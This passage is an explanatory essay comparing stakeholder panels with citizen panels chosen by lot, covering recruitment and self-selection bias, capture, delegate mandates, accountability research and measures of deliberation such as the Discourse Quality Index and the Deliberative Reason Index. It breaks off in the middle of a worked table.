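# Stakeholder panels and randomly selected citizen panels: what the comparisons show

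## The two kinds of panel and why they are hard to compare

Governments, regulators and health services often want outside advice before they decide a contested question, such as where to allow a mine or whether to pay for an expensive drug. They commonly get it from one of two kinds of panel. A stakeholder panel is made up of people who speak for an organisation or organised interest, such as an industry association, a trade union, an environmental group or a patients' charity. A citizen panel is made up of ordinary people recruited by lottery, usually with a balance of ages, sexes, regions and levels of education. Citizens' juries, consensus conferences and citizens' assemblies are all citizen panels and differ mainly in size and length. Political scientists call selection by lottery "sortition". The commissioner is the body that sets up a panel, frames its question and receives its report.

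Canada's regional advisory boards for mining, forestry and other resource industries are stakeholder panels. Many exist because a statute requires public input on environmental effects, and they meet regularly to consider development proposals. The Swiss Citizens' Assembly of 2025 was a citizen panel. Its 100 members voted on proposals about health promotion, including a stricter ban on advertising for alcohol and nicotine, and presented their report to a member of the federal government in May 2025, according to Zentrum für Demokratie Aarau's *Closing event of the Citizens’ Assembly 2025* (2025).

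There are also mixed panels, in which citizens picked by lot sit as full members beside politicians or stakeholder representatives. Ireland's Constitutional Convention, with 66 citizens and 33 politicians, is the best-known case. Panels that mix citizens with interest groups seem to be rarer. In *Stakeholder and Citizen Roles in Public Deliberation*, Kahane, Loptson and colleagues (2013) looked for them in Canada and Australia and found few in which the two groups deliberated together by design.

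### How members get their seats

To fill a stakeholder panel, a commissioner lists the interests that a decision affects and asks organisations to send someone. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, in a 2020 report for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), call this a "closed" call, in contrast to an "open" call that anyone may answer. Who gets a seat depends largely on the commissioner's list. Kahane and colleagues point out that officials usually start from the groups they already know and lean towards those with a reputation for being reasonable and well organised. In Alberta, for instance, the provincial government and industry regard the conservation group Ducks Unlimited and the Pembina Institute, an environmental think tank, as open to collaboration, and both organisations regularly get seats. Other environmental organisations regard them as co-opted for that reason.

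A citizen panel normally fills its seats in two steps. The organisers post invitations to many randomly chosen people or households, then run a second lottery among those who accept, using quotas so that the final group roughly matches the population on a few traits. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found this two-stage method in 59% of the cases they collected. The organisers of the Swiss assembly wrote to around 22,000 people, of whom 2,004 registered, and the second lottery selected 100 of them, according to the University of Zurich's *Sortition*.

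If a group makes up 10% of the population, a randomly selected panel of 30 will very probably include at least one of its members, but may well include only one. The Citizens Council that once advised NICE, the body that appraises treatments for England's health service, was this size. If every seat is filled by an independent random draw from the whole population, each has a 0.9 probability of going to someone outside the group. The chance that all 30 do is 0.9 to the power 30, or about 4%, and the chance that the panel includes one member of the group or none is about 18%.

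A small random panel is less reliable at matching the public's balance of opinion than at including different kinds of people. Spada and Peixoto (2025) report in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* that the median panel in the OECD's database has 40 members, which gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. If 60% of the public favours a policy, a random panel of 40 could easily start with between 45% and 75% in favour.

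All of this assumes that invited people accept, but most don't. The median acceptance rate across the 343 cases with usable figures is 4%, and nine in ten cases fall below 11%. These figures are rough because organisers count acceptance differently. For a 2017 assembly on Brexit, 2,742 of the 5,000 people contacted expressed interest and 1,155 agreed to enter the draw, so the rate is either 55% or 23%. Low acceptance is a problem only if some groups accept less often than others. Suppose members of the 10% group accept at a rate of 1% and everybody else at 4%. The group then makes up under 3% of the volunteers, and the chance that a simple draw of 30 volunteers includes nobody from it rises from 4% to about 44%.

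Quotas correct self-selection bias for the traits they cover, but a group that hardly volunteers may have too few volunteers to fill its share of seats. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, analysed Climate Assembly UK, a national panel of 110. Invitations went to 30,000 households, reaching about 60,000 people, of whom 1,715 joined the pool. The pool contained four people who were "not at all concerned" about climate change, although that group's share of the population amounted to 6.5 of the 110 seats.

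As a remedy, Flanigan and colleagues propose estimating how likely each volunteer was to accept the invitation and weighting the second draw by the inverse of that probability. Someone from a group that accepts 1% of the time gets four times the chance in that draw of someone from a group that accepts 4% of the time, so both had about the same overall chance of a seat when the invitations went out. But the estimate rests on recorded traits such as age, education and region. If talkative people accept more often than shy ones, or the politically hopeful more often than the cynical, the algorithm cannot account for the difference. Spada and Peixoto make the same objection to quotas generally.

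A recent Austrian experiment gives an idea of how large the leftover bias can be. The Good Council was a private citizen panel that the heiress and activist Marlene Engelhorn started in 2024 to discuss wealth inequality and give away €25 million. The organisers invited 10,000 people and seated 50, who closely matched the Austrian population across 35 categories. In *The Good Council*, Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) surveyed three groups: the members, volunteers who were not drawn, and a sample of the general public. They scored support for taxing wealth and inheritance from 0 (neither tax) to 1 (both). After adjusting for background, the volunteers who were not drawn scored about 0.11 higher than the public. Taking part added only 0.0002, so the members' unusual support for these taxes came from who had volunteered.

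Caution is needed because only 305 of the 1,374 unsuccessful volunteers agreed to join the study, and these may have been the keenest. An activist's project on wealth may also attract a more lopsided pool than a ministry's panel on a less engaging topic. But the direction of the result fits other research. *Fair Enough?*, by Paulis, Pilet and colleagues, describes participants in such panels as more engaged with politics or with the issue than the average person. The Swiss organisers added political orientation to their quotas because, as the University of Zurich's *Composition* explains, demographic balance alone does not guarantee a wide range of opinions.

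### Openness, opinion change, expertise and capture

People who prefer one kind of panel to the other usually have one of four things in mind.

Openness is the willingness to consider opposing reasons, whether or not one's opinion then changes. A member can listen carefully, restate the other side fairly and still vote as before. Opinion change can be measured as gross change, the number of members who move in either direction, or as net change, the difference between the numbers moving each way. If six members of a panel of 30 move towards a proposal and six move away from it, gross change is twelve people and net change is zero. Opinion change alone is poor evidence of openness, since people also change their minds because they are tired, deferential or badly informed.

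Expertise includes what members know when they arrive and how well they can use it. Organised groups have staff who research policy, and the groups often know the history of an issue and how the ministry concerned usually works. Most citizens arrive with little of this. They can learn a great deal in a few days, but only from materials and speakers that somebody else has chosen.

That dependence leads to capture, meaning control of a panel's agenda, information, membership or conclusions by an interest that its decision affects. People usually worry about capture in stakeholder panels, where one well-resourced group may reframe the discussion to suit itself. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė argue that random selection can insulate a process from special interests, but they cite MASS LBP, a Canadian firm that runs such lotteries, and offer no measurement. Their claim is plausible for membership,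 because a lobby can't easily plant its people in a random draw. However, Spada and Peixoto note that volunteers with rare combinations of traits have better odds in the second draw, so publishing the quotas makes the draw easier to manipulate. The lottery doesn't protect the agenda or the briefing papers. Kahane and colleagues suggest that citizens may be more open to manipulation through process and materials than a truly diverse set of stakeholders, who can recognise a skewed briefing.

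### Who counts as a partisan

Much research sorts forums by whether the participants arrive with a position to defend. Hendriks, Dryzek and Hunold (2007), in *Turning up the Heat*, used German cases to compare forums of partisans, "such as key 'stakeholders'", with forums of non-partisans such as lay citizens. The division is useful, but it groups people in quite different situations together as "partisans".

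A politician answers to voters and a party, and may later vote in parliament on the panel's recommendation. An interest-group delegate answers to an organisation, which can instruct or replace its delegate and may insist on being consulted before any concession. A person directly affected by the decision, such as a patient whose drug is under review, has the most at stake and often knows things nobody else in the room knows, but has no instructions from anyone and is free to change their mind. These roles can overlap, as when a patients' charity sends a patient, but a finding that politicians listened well to citizens is weak evidence of how a trade association's delegate would behave, and findings about either group are weak evidence about patients.

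Kahane and colleagues distinguish stakeholders from citizens by affiliation. They define a stakeholder as someone who represents a formally constituted group with a collective interest, and they count everyone else as a citizen, including a passionate individual campaigner. They chose this rule because Canadian and Australian officials already use it. Alberta's government, for example, tends to run separate "stakeholder" and "citizen" streams. The rule also makes an unaffiliated patient a citizen, although most health officials would not use the word that way.

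When 24 researchers and practitioners discussed a draft in a workshop held by video link between Edmonton and Sydney, the distinction between stakeholders and citizens became unclear in several places. Some Australian practitioners objected that every citizen has a stake in public decisions, so reserving the word "stakeholder" for organised groups makes those groups look more important than everyone else. Others described "hyper-interested" individuals who know the local planning laws by heart, attend everything, and behave in meetings much as an organisation's representative would. They suggested placing individuals and groups on a single spectrum from unengaged to highly engaged. People who come from an ethnic, religious or indigenous community but don't represent an organisation in it are also hard to classify, and organisers often seat them on stakeholder panels anyway. Random selection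 blurs the distinction further, because it can pick someone whose job depends on the outcome.

The workshop and literature review behind the article are good evidence of how practitioners think about the two roles, but not of how the two kinds of participant behave. The article presents its generalisations as prompts for further research.

### People or process

Citizen panels and stakeholder panels almost always differ in more than their membership, which makes their results hard to compare. If 40% of the members of a citizen panel changed their minds and only 10% of the members of a stakeholder panel did, those other differences could explain the gap, so it would not show that citizens are more open.

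The two kinds of panel are usually given different tasks. According to Kahane and colleagues, governments that combine them most commonly bring in stakeholders early, to set the agenda and frame the issues, and citizens later, to test a draft against informed public opinion or advise on details. Edmonton did roughly this with its environmental plan. In 2010 about 250 people from business, environmental groups, government and elsewhere attended workshops where they judged how serious the city's problems were and which policies deserved study. Late in 2012, after the council had adopted the plan and experts and stakeholders had been consulted again, 56 citizens spent six full days on its energy and climate chapter. They learned about the issues, set out their values and made recommendations. Kahane and Loptson helped to convene that panel. Being asked to set out their values is one obvious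 reason the citizens might have talked about values more than the stakeholders had.

A stakeholder delegate who makes a concession also has to explain it to an employer or a membership, while a citizen panel member does not. The decision rules differ too. Spada and Peixoto list several practice guides that recommend a threshold of around 80% support for a citizen panel's proposals, whereas a stakeholder panel that works by full consensus gives each organisation a veto. Either rule will affect what members choose to propose.

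The two kinds of panel differ just as much in length and support. The citizen panels in the OECD's collection met for 3.7 days on average, spread over about six and a half weeks, and most of them heard from invited experts. Stakeholder bodies may meet once at short notice or sit for years, and their members can generally work from documents that haven't been rewritten for lay readers. The OECD (2025) guidelines on citizen participation stress that individual citizens need different methods from stakeholders. This is probably sound advice for a ministry, but it widens the gap between the two kinds of panel and makes their results harder to compare.

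Stakeholders also have a role in citizen panels. They commonly appear as witnesses, and for high-profile panels they often sit on an advisory committee that vets the briefing materials.

Even a careful experiment can fail to show which part of a panel's process changed its members' views. The Austrian study separated the effect of volunteering from the effect of taking part, and found that taking part strongly increased agreement on the design of a tax. Of the members who answered the survey, 87% favoured a wealth tax that exempts the first €1 million, a threshold that had already appeared on the council's website. Disslbacher and colleagues say their design cannot separate the effects of information, discussion and framing. The same problem arises when comparing citizen panels with stakeholder panels, which also differ in membership.

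A fair test would give both kinds of panel the same question, briefing, facilitators, timetable and voting rule. It would also need many panels. Members influence one another, so one domineering speaker may lead a panel of either kind to an unusual conclusion. For this reason, Spada and Peixoto argue that a single panel counts as one cluster in a trial, however many people sit on it. Four stakeholder panels and four citizen panels of twenty people each have 160 participants but form only eight clusters. Researchers also cannot randomly assign volunteers to be delegates of the chemical industry. Delegates have years of knowledge and settled opinions as well as a mandate, so if they change their views less than citizens do, the mandate may not be the reason.

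## What theory predicts about delegates and citizens chosen by lot

Theorists expect a delegate's mandate, prior knowledge and ties to a cause to have different effects. Some of these predictions favour citizen panels, others stakeholder panels, and several depend on details that a commissioner can change.

### The limits of a mandate

The best-known model of delegation comes from the study of treaties. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) described national leaders as playing two games at once, one with foreign governments and one with the people at home who have to ratify the result. He called the range of agreements that a side would ratify its "win-set". A deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap. Before the Falklands War, for example, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements that failed at home.

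The delegate of a trade association or an environmental coalition is in a similar position. Suppose a panel has to decide how far factories should cut a pollutant, on a scale from 0 (no cut) to 100 (complete elimination). The trade association will accept no cut above 40 and the environmental coalition none below 50, so no figure satisfies both.

The association has nine firms, and five must approve any deal. The largest cuts they would accept are 30, 34, 36, 38, 40, 45, 48, 50 and 55, so 40 is the highest figure that five of them support. The coalition has nine groups and the same rule. The smallest cuts they would accept are 35, 40, 44, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70, so 50 is the lowest figure that five support. Only four firms and four groups would accept 45, so neither delegate can sign a deal at that figure. One more firm and one more group would be enough, but the members who would have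 to change their minds aren't in the room to hear the arguments.

Delegates have to consult their organisations, so a delegate can be persuaded and still vote no. If the model is right, delegates' private opinions should change more than their recorded positions, and the difference should shrink when their organisations give them more discretion. Citizens chosen by lot have nobody to consult, so their votes should change along with their opinions.

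Laboratory evidence modestly supports the model. Druckman (1993), in *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation*, pooled 25 years of bargaining experiments and compared eight influences on how much negotiators compromised. People who represented a group compromised less than those who represented only themselves, but the average correlation was 0.24, the second weakest of the eight and equivalent to about 6% of the variation. The effect was stronger in experiments where teammates watched the bargaining or the delegate answered to a superior, conditions many real delegates face. *Negotiating as a Group Representative*, a later review, reports that hard-line constituents influence their representatives more than conciliatory ones do.

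Preparation had a larger effect than representation. Negotiators who had planned a strategy beforehand, usually with their own side, conceded less than those who had studied the issues (correlation 0.39). Citizen panels normally start by studying the issues, so preparation may explain part of any difference in flexibility between them and stakeholder panels. A commissioner could ask delegates to study the issues first too.

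These influences also seem to add up. In a simulated conference on industrial emissions, Druckman combined several of them, and the effect on yielding was 0.59, compared with an average of 0.31 for influences tested one at a time. Stakeholder panels often combine them too. Most of the experiments lasted under two hours and used role-players whose jobs were not at stake, so they may understate the pressure on a real delegate.

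### Having to justify oneself

Psychologists have found that how rigid accountability makes people depends on whether they have already taken a position and whether they know what their audience wants to hear.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. They promised some participants confidentiality and told the others to expect a recorded conversation in which they would justify their opinions to another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Some participants wrote their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and others wrote them afterwards. Coders scored the written thoughts for complexity, from 1 for a one-sided view to 7 for an account that connects several perspectives.

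Among people who wrote before taking a position, expecting a listener of unknown views raised the average score from 1.56 to 2.05. They seem to have anticipated objections, which the researchers call "preemptive self-criticism". Among people who had already taken a position, it lowered the score from 1.64 to 1.39, because they concentrated on defending themselves. People who knew the listener's politics and had not yet taken a position moved towards the listener's views. On a seven-point scale where higher means more liberal, they averaged 5.49 for a liberal listener and 4.37 for a conservative one, compared with 4.80 when their answers were confidential.

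A delegate whose organisation has published its position, and whose members' views are well known, should mostly defend that position, while a citizen who has said nothing in public and is sitting among strangers should think more even-handedly. This pattern should reverse when the commitments change. Citizens who have to declare a view on the first morning should become more defensive, and delegates should be more open on a new issue where their organisation has no policy yet. A study could test whether early commitment causes defensiveness, without changing who takes part, by varying when members of one kind of panel commit to a view.

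Citizens may also conform if they can guess what the facilitators or the commissioner would like. In an interview published in Government Executive (2017), Tetlock describes "elastic-band shifts", in which people move their views towards an audience's and return to their own once the audience has gone. Opinion change on a panel's last day is therefore weaker evidence of persuasion than change that lasts for some months.

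The differences in the 1989 experiment were small. Even the best group averaged about 2 on a scale where 3 means recognising two sides of a question, and the audience was a fellow participant with no power over anyone's career. *Do the Right Thing* came closer to a delegate's work by putting advertising agency staff through a simulated meeting. It found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information their own constituency found acceptable, which was not always the most accurate. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a review of 266 experiments, found many benefits for individual judgement but warns that the results don't always carry over to public administration.

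The form of accountability also matters. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) concludes that self-critical thinking is most likely when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and which cares about how they reasoned. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) distinguishes between holding intelligence analysts accountable for their process and for their outcomes. An organisation could likewise judge its delegate on how well they argued and reported back, instead of on how little they conceded. But Tetlock and Mellers caution that process accountability can turn into an empty ritual, so judging delegates this way would not guarantee openness.

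### Who organises and who pays

The theory of concentrated interests explains why only some people have a delegate. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often fail to organise. Everyone benefits from a successful campaign, including those who did nothing for it, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake overcome this more easily.

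Suppose a product rule would cost ten million households €2 a year each and bring five firms €4 million a year each, so that the total cost and the total gain are both €20 million a year. A firm could sensibly pay €200,000 for a delegate who raises the chance of getting the rule by ten percentage points, since that is worth €400,000 to the firm in the first year alone. No household would gain by spending more than €2 to stop the rule, and €2 is too little to have any effect.

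A commissioner who invites existing organisations will therefore find the firms more easily than the households. A consumer association may represent the households, but it usually has fewer staff. Theory thus predicts that stakeholder panels will tend to reach agreements at the expense of people who have no seat. Unanimous support within a panel isn't evidence against this prediction, because the people who lose out may not be on the panel.

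The theory of regulatory capture describes what organised groups do once they have access. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They can do this without bribery. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, the political theorist Bagg (2024) describes "information capture", in which officials who rely on an industry for facts end up favouring it by default, and "cultural capture", in which shared social networks and norms have a similar effect. Industry influence on a panel should then be greatest on technical questions that get little press coverage, where few others can check the facts.

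### The lottery as protection

Bagg sees random selection mainly as a defence against capture. He points out that Athens and the medieval Italian republics used lotteries largely to stop factions from taking over public offices, and much less to make those offices mirror the population. A lottery, he argues, closes three channels of influence:

- Powerful interests can't choose the members, as they can when they influence an appointment or fund an election.
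- Members with no political career have little reason to please a future employer or a party leadership.
- Ordinary people are less likely to share the blind spots of the political class.

Random selection gives measurable protection in the first channel. If 5% of people have ties to an industry, a random panel of 24 will contain 1.2 of them on average, and four or more only about 3% of the time. A commissioner might routinely give the industry four seats on a stakeholder panel of the same size.

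Self-selection can weaken this protection. If people with ties accept invitations twice as often as others, and no quota corrects for it, they make up about 9.5% of the volunteers. A panel of 24 then contains 2.3 of them on average, and the chance of four or more rises to about 19%. Bagg would make service on his proposed citizen juries compulsory, partly to avoid this problem.

Bagg is also much less optimistic about what happens after the draw. Citizens writing policy on a complicated subject need a lot of training, and whoever provides it gains influence. Landa and Pevnick (2020) criticise sortition on related grounds in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, and Bagg draws on their paper to describe a dilemma about how long members should serve. Short terms leave members dependent on how facilitators frame the issues, while long terms give them time to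 form factions and build political careers.

Bagg's solution is to narrow the jury's task. Jurors would hear two openly partisan advocates argue over a specific question, such as whether officials who approved a merger had favoured a private interest over the public one. They would need days of preparation instead of years, and most of their information would come from people whose interests they knew. Bagg is writing about bodies with real power, and an advisory panel is a less valuable target for capture. Still, his argument implies that both kinds of citizen panel should be hardest to capture when they answer a narrow question after hearing opposing sides, and easiest when they have an open-ended brief and a single source of information.

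### Discussion among the like-minded

When people who already agree discuss an issue, they often end up with a more extreme version of their original view. Psychologists call this group polarisation. It happens partly because most of the new arguments people hear support their existing view, and partly because they like to be seen as firmly on the group's side.

When a stakeholder panel seats real opponents, their joint discussions should be fairly unlikely to push members toward more extreme views. The risk is greater in the separate meetings where each side prepares, which may be one reason why negotiators who plan strategy with their own side yield less. In a citizen panel, the risk depends on who volunteers. Members of Austria's Good Council came from a pool that already favoured taxing wealth more than the public did, and discussion in such a group could push it further in that direction.

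Facilitation seems to reduce polarisation. Bächtiger and Beste (2017), in *Deliberative Citizens, (Non)Deliberative Politicians*, cite an experiment by Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues on the future of the Swedish language in Finland. Groups polarised in free discussion, but the tendency reversed in groups with a facilitator and explicit rules for discussion. The theory therefore predicts that lopsided groups will become more extreme when they talk without structure, whether their members are delegates or citizens chosen by lot.

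### The case for delegates

The main reasons for inviting delegates, despite the problems described so far, are their mandate and knowledge.

Delegates know which proposals have already failed, what a measure would cost and what their members would refuse to do. This knowledge can help them find deals that outsiders would miss. In the pollution example, the parties had only one number to bargain over. If they could also negotiate the deadline and monitoring, the firms might accept 45 in return for five extra years, and the environmental groups might accept 45 in return for independent monitoring. Warren, Mansbridge and colleagues argue that negotiators who reason together can often discover possibilities they had not thought of before. They add that closed meetings, long service and side-payments make this easier but can all conflict with democratic principles.

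Expertise does have a drawback. Bagg notes that politicians and officials are better informed than ordinary people, but their political views are more central to their identity, so new information is less likely to change their minds. The same may well be true of someone who has spent twenty years working for a cause.

Delegates can also commit their organisations. In a 2008 lecture, Susskind, a planning scholar and mediator, described how about forty stakeholder representatives signed an agreement on a revised development project after a year of mediated talks. The agreement committed the developer and the city to payments and other undertakings. Randomly selected citizens could have recommended the same terms but could not have committed the developer or the city to them. The bodies that commission citizen panels are free to ignore their recommendations, and the political theorist John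 Dryzek, whom Bächtiger and Beste quote, judges that panels with little or no effect on public decisions outnumber those with some effect. Whether stakeholder agreements last is a separate empirical question.

The most serious objection to citizen panels is their lack of accountability. If a delegate gives away too much, the organisation can replace them. Nobody authorised the members of a citizen panel to speak for anyone, and nobody can remove them for a bad recommendation. The philosopher Cristina Lafont also objects, in Bächtiger and Beste's summary, that citizen panels reach conclusions for reasons that most voters are unlikely to appreciate fully, which undermines the panels' legitimacy as policymakers. Her objection extends to the opinion change that supporters count as a success, because the more a panel learns and changes its mind, the further its views may move from those of the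 public it resembled at the start.

One reply is that voters can reasonably trust people like themselves who have studied an issue and have no party to please. Bächtiger and Beste report some evidence for this from British Columbia and Ireland, where voters who knew more about the citizen assembly were more likely to support its recommendation in a referendum. Voters who follow politics closely may differ from others in other ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that knowing about the assembly led them to support its recommendation. The objection is also weaker when a panel only advises and elected politicians decide.

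Delegates are accountable to the members of the organizations they represent. The public can't dismiss a delegate, but an industry association can dismiss one who concedes too much to the public.

### Whether the setting matters more than the participants

Bächtiger and Beste argue that politicians and citizens can both deliberate well under suitable institutions, contrary to the common view that politicians are unwilling and citizens unable. For politicians, favourable conditions include coalition government, second chambers, closed-door meetings, weak party discipline, moderate parties and an issue that isn't too polarised. When several coincide, parliamentary debates can come close to the ideal of reasoned and respectful discussion. Politicians justify their positions more fully in public but treat opponents with more respect in private.

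The suitable conditions for citizens are balanced information, access to experts and active facilitation. Europolis, a discussion event for citizens from across the European Union, provided all three. Almost 30% of participants both gave a sophisticated justification and listened respectfully. Participants' justifications were slightly weaker than those in an average parliamentary debate, but they showed significantly more respect than politicians do under ordinary party competition. Their discussions fell short of the best parliamentary debates. Working-class participants from eastern and southern Europe were less likely to meet most of the standards, though the researchers found no sign that this reduced their influence.

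If the argument is right, moving delegates into a private, well-facilitated forum should narrow the gap between them and citizens. The prediction is plausible, but the parliamentary evidence is about politicians, who can often change position without asking an organisation first. Bächtiger and Beste also concede that the conditions in which politicians deliberate best are rare, that party strategy limits what institutions can achieve, and that no test can reliably separate sincere deliberation from skilful rhetoric. They quote the political scientist Gerry Mackie's worry that every arrangement known to improve parliamentary discussion also makes politicians less accountable to voters. A commissioner who lets delegates talk privately and freely would face the same trade-off between better discussion and the delegates' accountability to their organisations' members.

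The table sets out what these theories predict for each kind of panel, and the conditions under which each prediction should weaken.

| Dimension | Stakeholder panel | Citizen panel | Prediction weakens if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Delegates defend positions their organisations have published | Members weigh both sides more evenly | Delegates have no fixed position, or citizens declare theirs early |
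| Opinion change | Private views move more than votes | Views and votes move together | Organisations give delegates a free hand, or citizens conform to please an audience |
| Expertise | High from the start, but tied to a side | Low at first, rising with good briefing | Delegates lack staff, or citizens get too little time |
| Capture | Through seats, staff and control of facts | Through the agenda, briefing and facilitation | Weaker interests get seats and funding, or citizens hear opposing advocates on a narrow question |

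## How opinion change and the quality of discussion are measured

To test these predictions, researchers have to measure how far members' views moved and how well they discussed the question. A panel can do well on one measure and badly on another, so the results can depend a good deal on the method.

### Surveys before and after

The most common way to measure opinion change is to ask members the same questions before the first meeting and after the last. Suppose a researcher asks ten members whether to close a road through a rainforest. Five say yes and five say no. By the end, three of the supporters oppose closure and three of the opponents support it. The split is still five to five, so net change is zero, but six of the ten have switched sides, so gross change is 60%.

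Some of that 60% may have nothing to do with the panel, because people's answers to the same question vary a little from one survey to the next. Researchers can roughly estimate how much by giving both surveys to a control group that doesn't meet. If 20% of the control group also switch sides, the panel probably accounts for about 40 of the 60 points.

Even when measured accurately, opinion change is a poor indicator of openness. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Deliberation Happens* that group polarisation can change people's opinions without them really weighing reasons.

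Delegates usually know more than citizens at the start, which also complicates comparisons between them. Suppose an expert presents a fact that is new to 70% of the citizens and 10% of the delegates, and half of those who learn it in each group change their minds. Then 35% of the citizens change their minds but only 5% of the delegates, even though the two groups are equally open. Researchers who survey delegates should also make clear whether they are asking for the delegates' own opinions or their organisations' positions.

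A cheaper method is to ask people afterwards whether they changed their minds. Researchers in Finland checked such self-reports against survey answers at two events for randomly recruited citizens, one on nuclear power in 2006 with 135 participants and one on immigration in 2012 with 207. About a fifth of those who answered at each event said their position had changed. People who had switched sides on more survey questions were only slightly more likely to report a change (correlations of 0.19 and 0.24). People who had become more extreme were less likely to report one (−0.32 and −0.20).

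The wording may explain part of this. Someone who arrived mildly in favour of nuclear power and left strongly in favour could fairly say that their "position" had not changed. But the link between self-reports and measured change is too weak for self-reports to replace a survey taken beforehand.

### Scoring speeches

The best-known way to score the discussion itself is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which political scientists designed for parliamentary debates and published in 2003. Human coders read a transcript and score each speech separately. Bächtiger and colleagues (2022), in *Discourse Quality Index*, list five things that coders look for in the original version:

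- **Participation:** whether interruptions stop the speaker from making a point.
- **Justification:** whether the speaker gives no reason, a loosely connected reason, a reason that properly supports the conclusion, or an argument that examines the problem in depth or from several sides.
- **Content:** whether the speaker appeals to the interests of a particular group, to the common good, to both or to neither.
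- **Respect:** how the speaker treats other groups, their demands and their counterarguments.
- **Constructiveness:** whether the speaker merely states a position, appeals for compromise, or offers a proposal that might bring the sides together.

A delegate who says "our members oppose the levy" gives no justification. If the delegate adds that small firms would have to lay off staff, and that residents are right to want cleaner air, the scores for justification and respect both go up. The content category is awkward for comparing panels, though, since a stakeholder panel could score low on it simply because its members did their job of speaking for a particular group.

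Coders generally agree on scores for the quality of discussion, but adding the scores into one total can mislead. Across 29 parliamentary debates, speakers who gave sophisticated justifications also tended to appeal to the common good (a correlation of 0.61), but they were hardly more respectful than other speakers (0.08). Since private debates tend to score higher on respect and public ones on justification, a stakeholder panel that met in private and a citizen panel that met in public could have equal totals even if the first scored higher on respect and the second on justification.

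The original index also leaves out people who listen without speaking, and it can't detect when a skilled speaker is insincere. Michael Neblo and colleagues tried to fill the second gap by asking coders with different political views to judge whether speakers were sincere. The coders agreed about 80% of the time, according to Bächtiger and colleagues. That is encouraging, but a speaker who is good at faking sincerity could still mislead all of the coders.

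It is also hard to say what counts as a high score. John Dryzek complained that the index is "just a comparative measure", with no threshold for good deliberation. Bächtiger and Lindell responded in *"Benchmarking" Deliberative Quality across Sites* by looking for a best case to compare others with. They chose a Swiss parliamentary committee's debate from the 1990s on a constitutional article about language. The committee met behind closed doors, the issue wasn't very polarised, and members wanted a solution that every language group could accept. Independent coders had already picked out four of its sessions as close to the ideal.

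| Share of speeches with | Europolis citizens | Parliamentary debates in four countries | Four best Swiss committee sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated or in-depth justification | 10% | 39% | 68% |
| Appeal to the common good | 16% | 15% | 31% |
| Explicit respect | 16% | 12% | 39% |
| Disrespect | 4% | 24% | 7% |

Even the best sessions were far from perfect on every count, so it would be unreasonable to expect perfect scores. But these benchmark sessions involved professional politicians working in unusually good conditions, and Bächtiger and Lindell doubt that citizens should have to argue at the same level.

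Results also depend heavily on whether quality is scored by speech or by participant. At Europolis, only 10% of speeches contained a sophisticated justification, but almost 30% of participants both gave a sophisticated justification and listened respectfully at some point. People who make many short remarks will tend to score lower by speech than people who deliver a few prepared statements, which could easily favour experienced delegates.

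### Who talks, who dominates and who listens

Counting turns and words is simpler than judging arguments. If a mixed panel has 20 citizens and 10 delegates, and the delegates speak half the words, each delegate speaks twice as much as each citizen on average. That is a fair measure of unequal participation but not of influence, because the citizens may have ignored everything the delegates said. Marlène Gerber, who studied Europolis, therefore also checks whether one group's arguments get a response from the others.

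Researchers can instead ask members whether anyone dominated the discussion. At Ireland's Constitutional Convention, where politicians sat beside citizens, researchers collected both survey answers and speech data. Members' ratings can capture influence that word counts miss, such as when a respected professor ends an argument with a short remark, but they also reflect irritation. *VisArgue*, by Gold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, describes simulated debates in which participants had to reach a unanimous decision. Participants were more likely to see someone as having blocked the decision if that person was less eloquent or voiced opposition more often. Panel members might similarly rate a lone dissenter as dominating the discussion.

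Listening is closer to openness than any of these. In *Listening Quality Index*, Scudder (2022) proposes scoring every listener from 0 to 6 for each speaker. The steps start with claiming to have listened, continue with letting the speaker finish, remembering what was said and responding to it, and end with the speaker feeling heard. Each step counts only if the listener has passed all the earlier ones, so someone who silences a speaker by interrupting scores at most 1, even if they remember what was said.

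This gives credit to quiet members, whom the DQI leaves out. But it takes a lot of work, because a panel of 30 has 870 pairings of listener and speaker. Members also have to answer questions about one another soon after the meeting, so researchers can't apply the full index to an old transcript.

### The Deliberative Reason Index

Simon Niemeyer and Francesco Veri take a different approach. Their Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) uses surveys to find out whether a group's conclusions fit its reasons. If two members see an issue in much the same way, they should want similar policies, and if they see it very differently, they should want different ones. The group doesn't have to agree. Niemeyer and Veri (2022), in *Deliberative Reason Index*, calculate the score as follows:

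1. Each member rates a set of statements about the issue, usually 20 to 40, and ranks a handful of policy options.
2. For every pair of members, the researcher calculates two rank correlations, one for the statements (ρ_s) and one for the options (ρ_o). A correlation of 1 means that the two members put everything in the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.
3. The pair's distance from perfect consistency is d = |ρ_o − ρ_s| / √2.
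4. A member's score is (λ − 2D) / λ, where D is the average distance over all pairs that include that member and λ is the theoretical maximum average distance for the group. The group's DRI is the average of its members' scores.

In a large group, λ is about 0.71, and the formula reduces to 1 minus twice the average gap between the two correlations. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) uses this form. A score of 1 means perfect consistency, and most real groups score between 0 and 1.

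In a small example using the simpler formula, Anna, Ben and Carla each rank five statements and five options. Anna and Ben rank the statements identically except for two neighbours that are swapped, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Carla ranks both the statements and the options in the exact reverse of Anna's order. At first, Ben's ranking of the options correlates only weakly with either of theirs.

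| Pair | Statements | Options before | Gap before | Options after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
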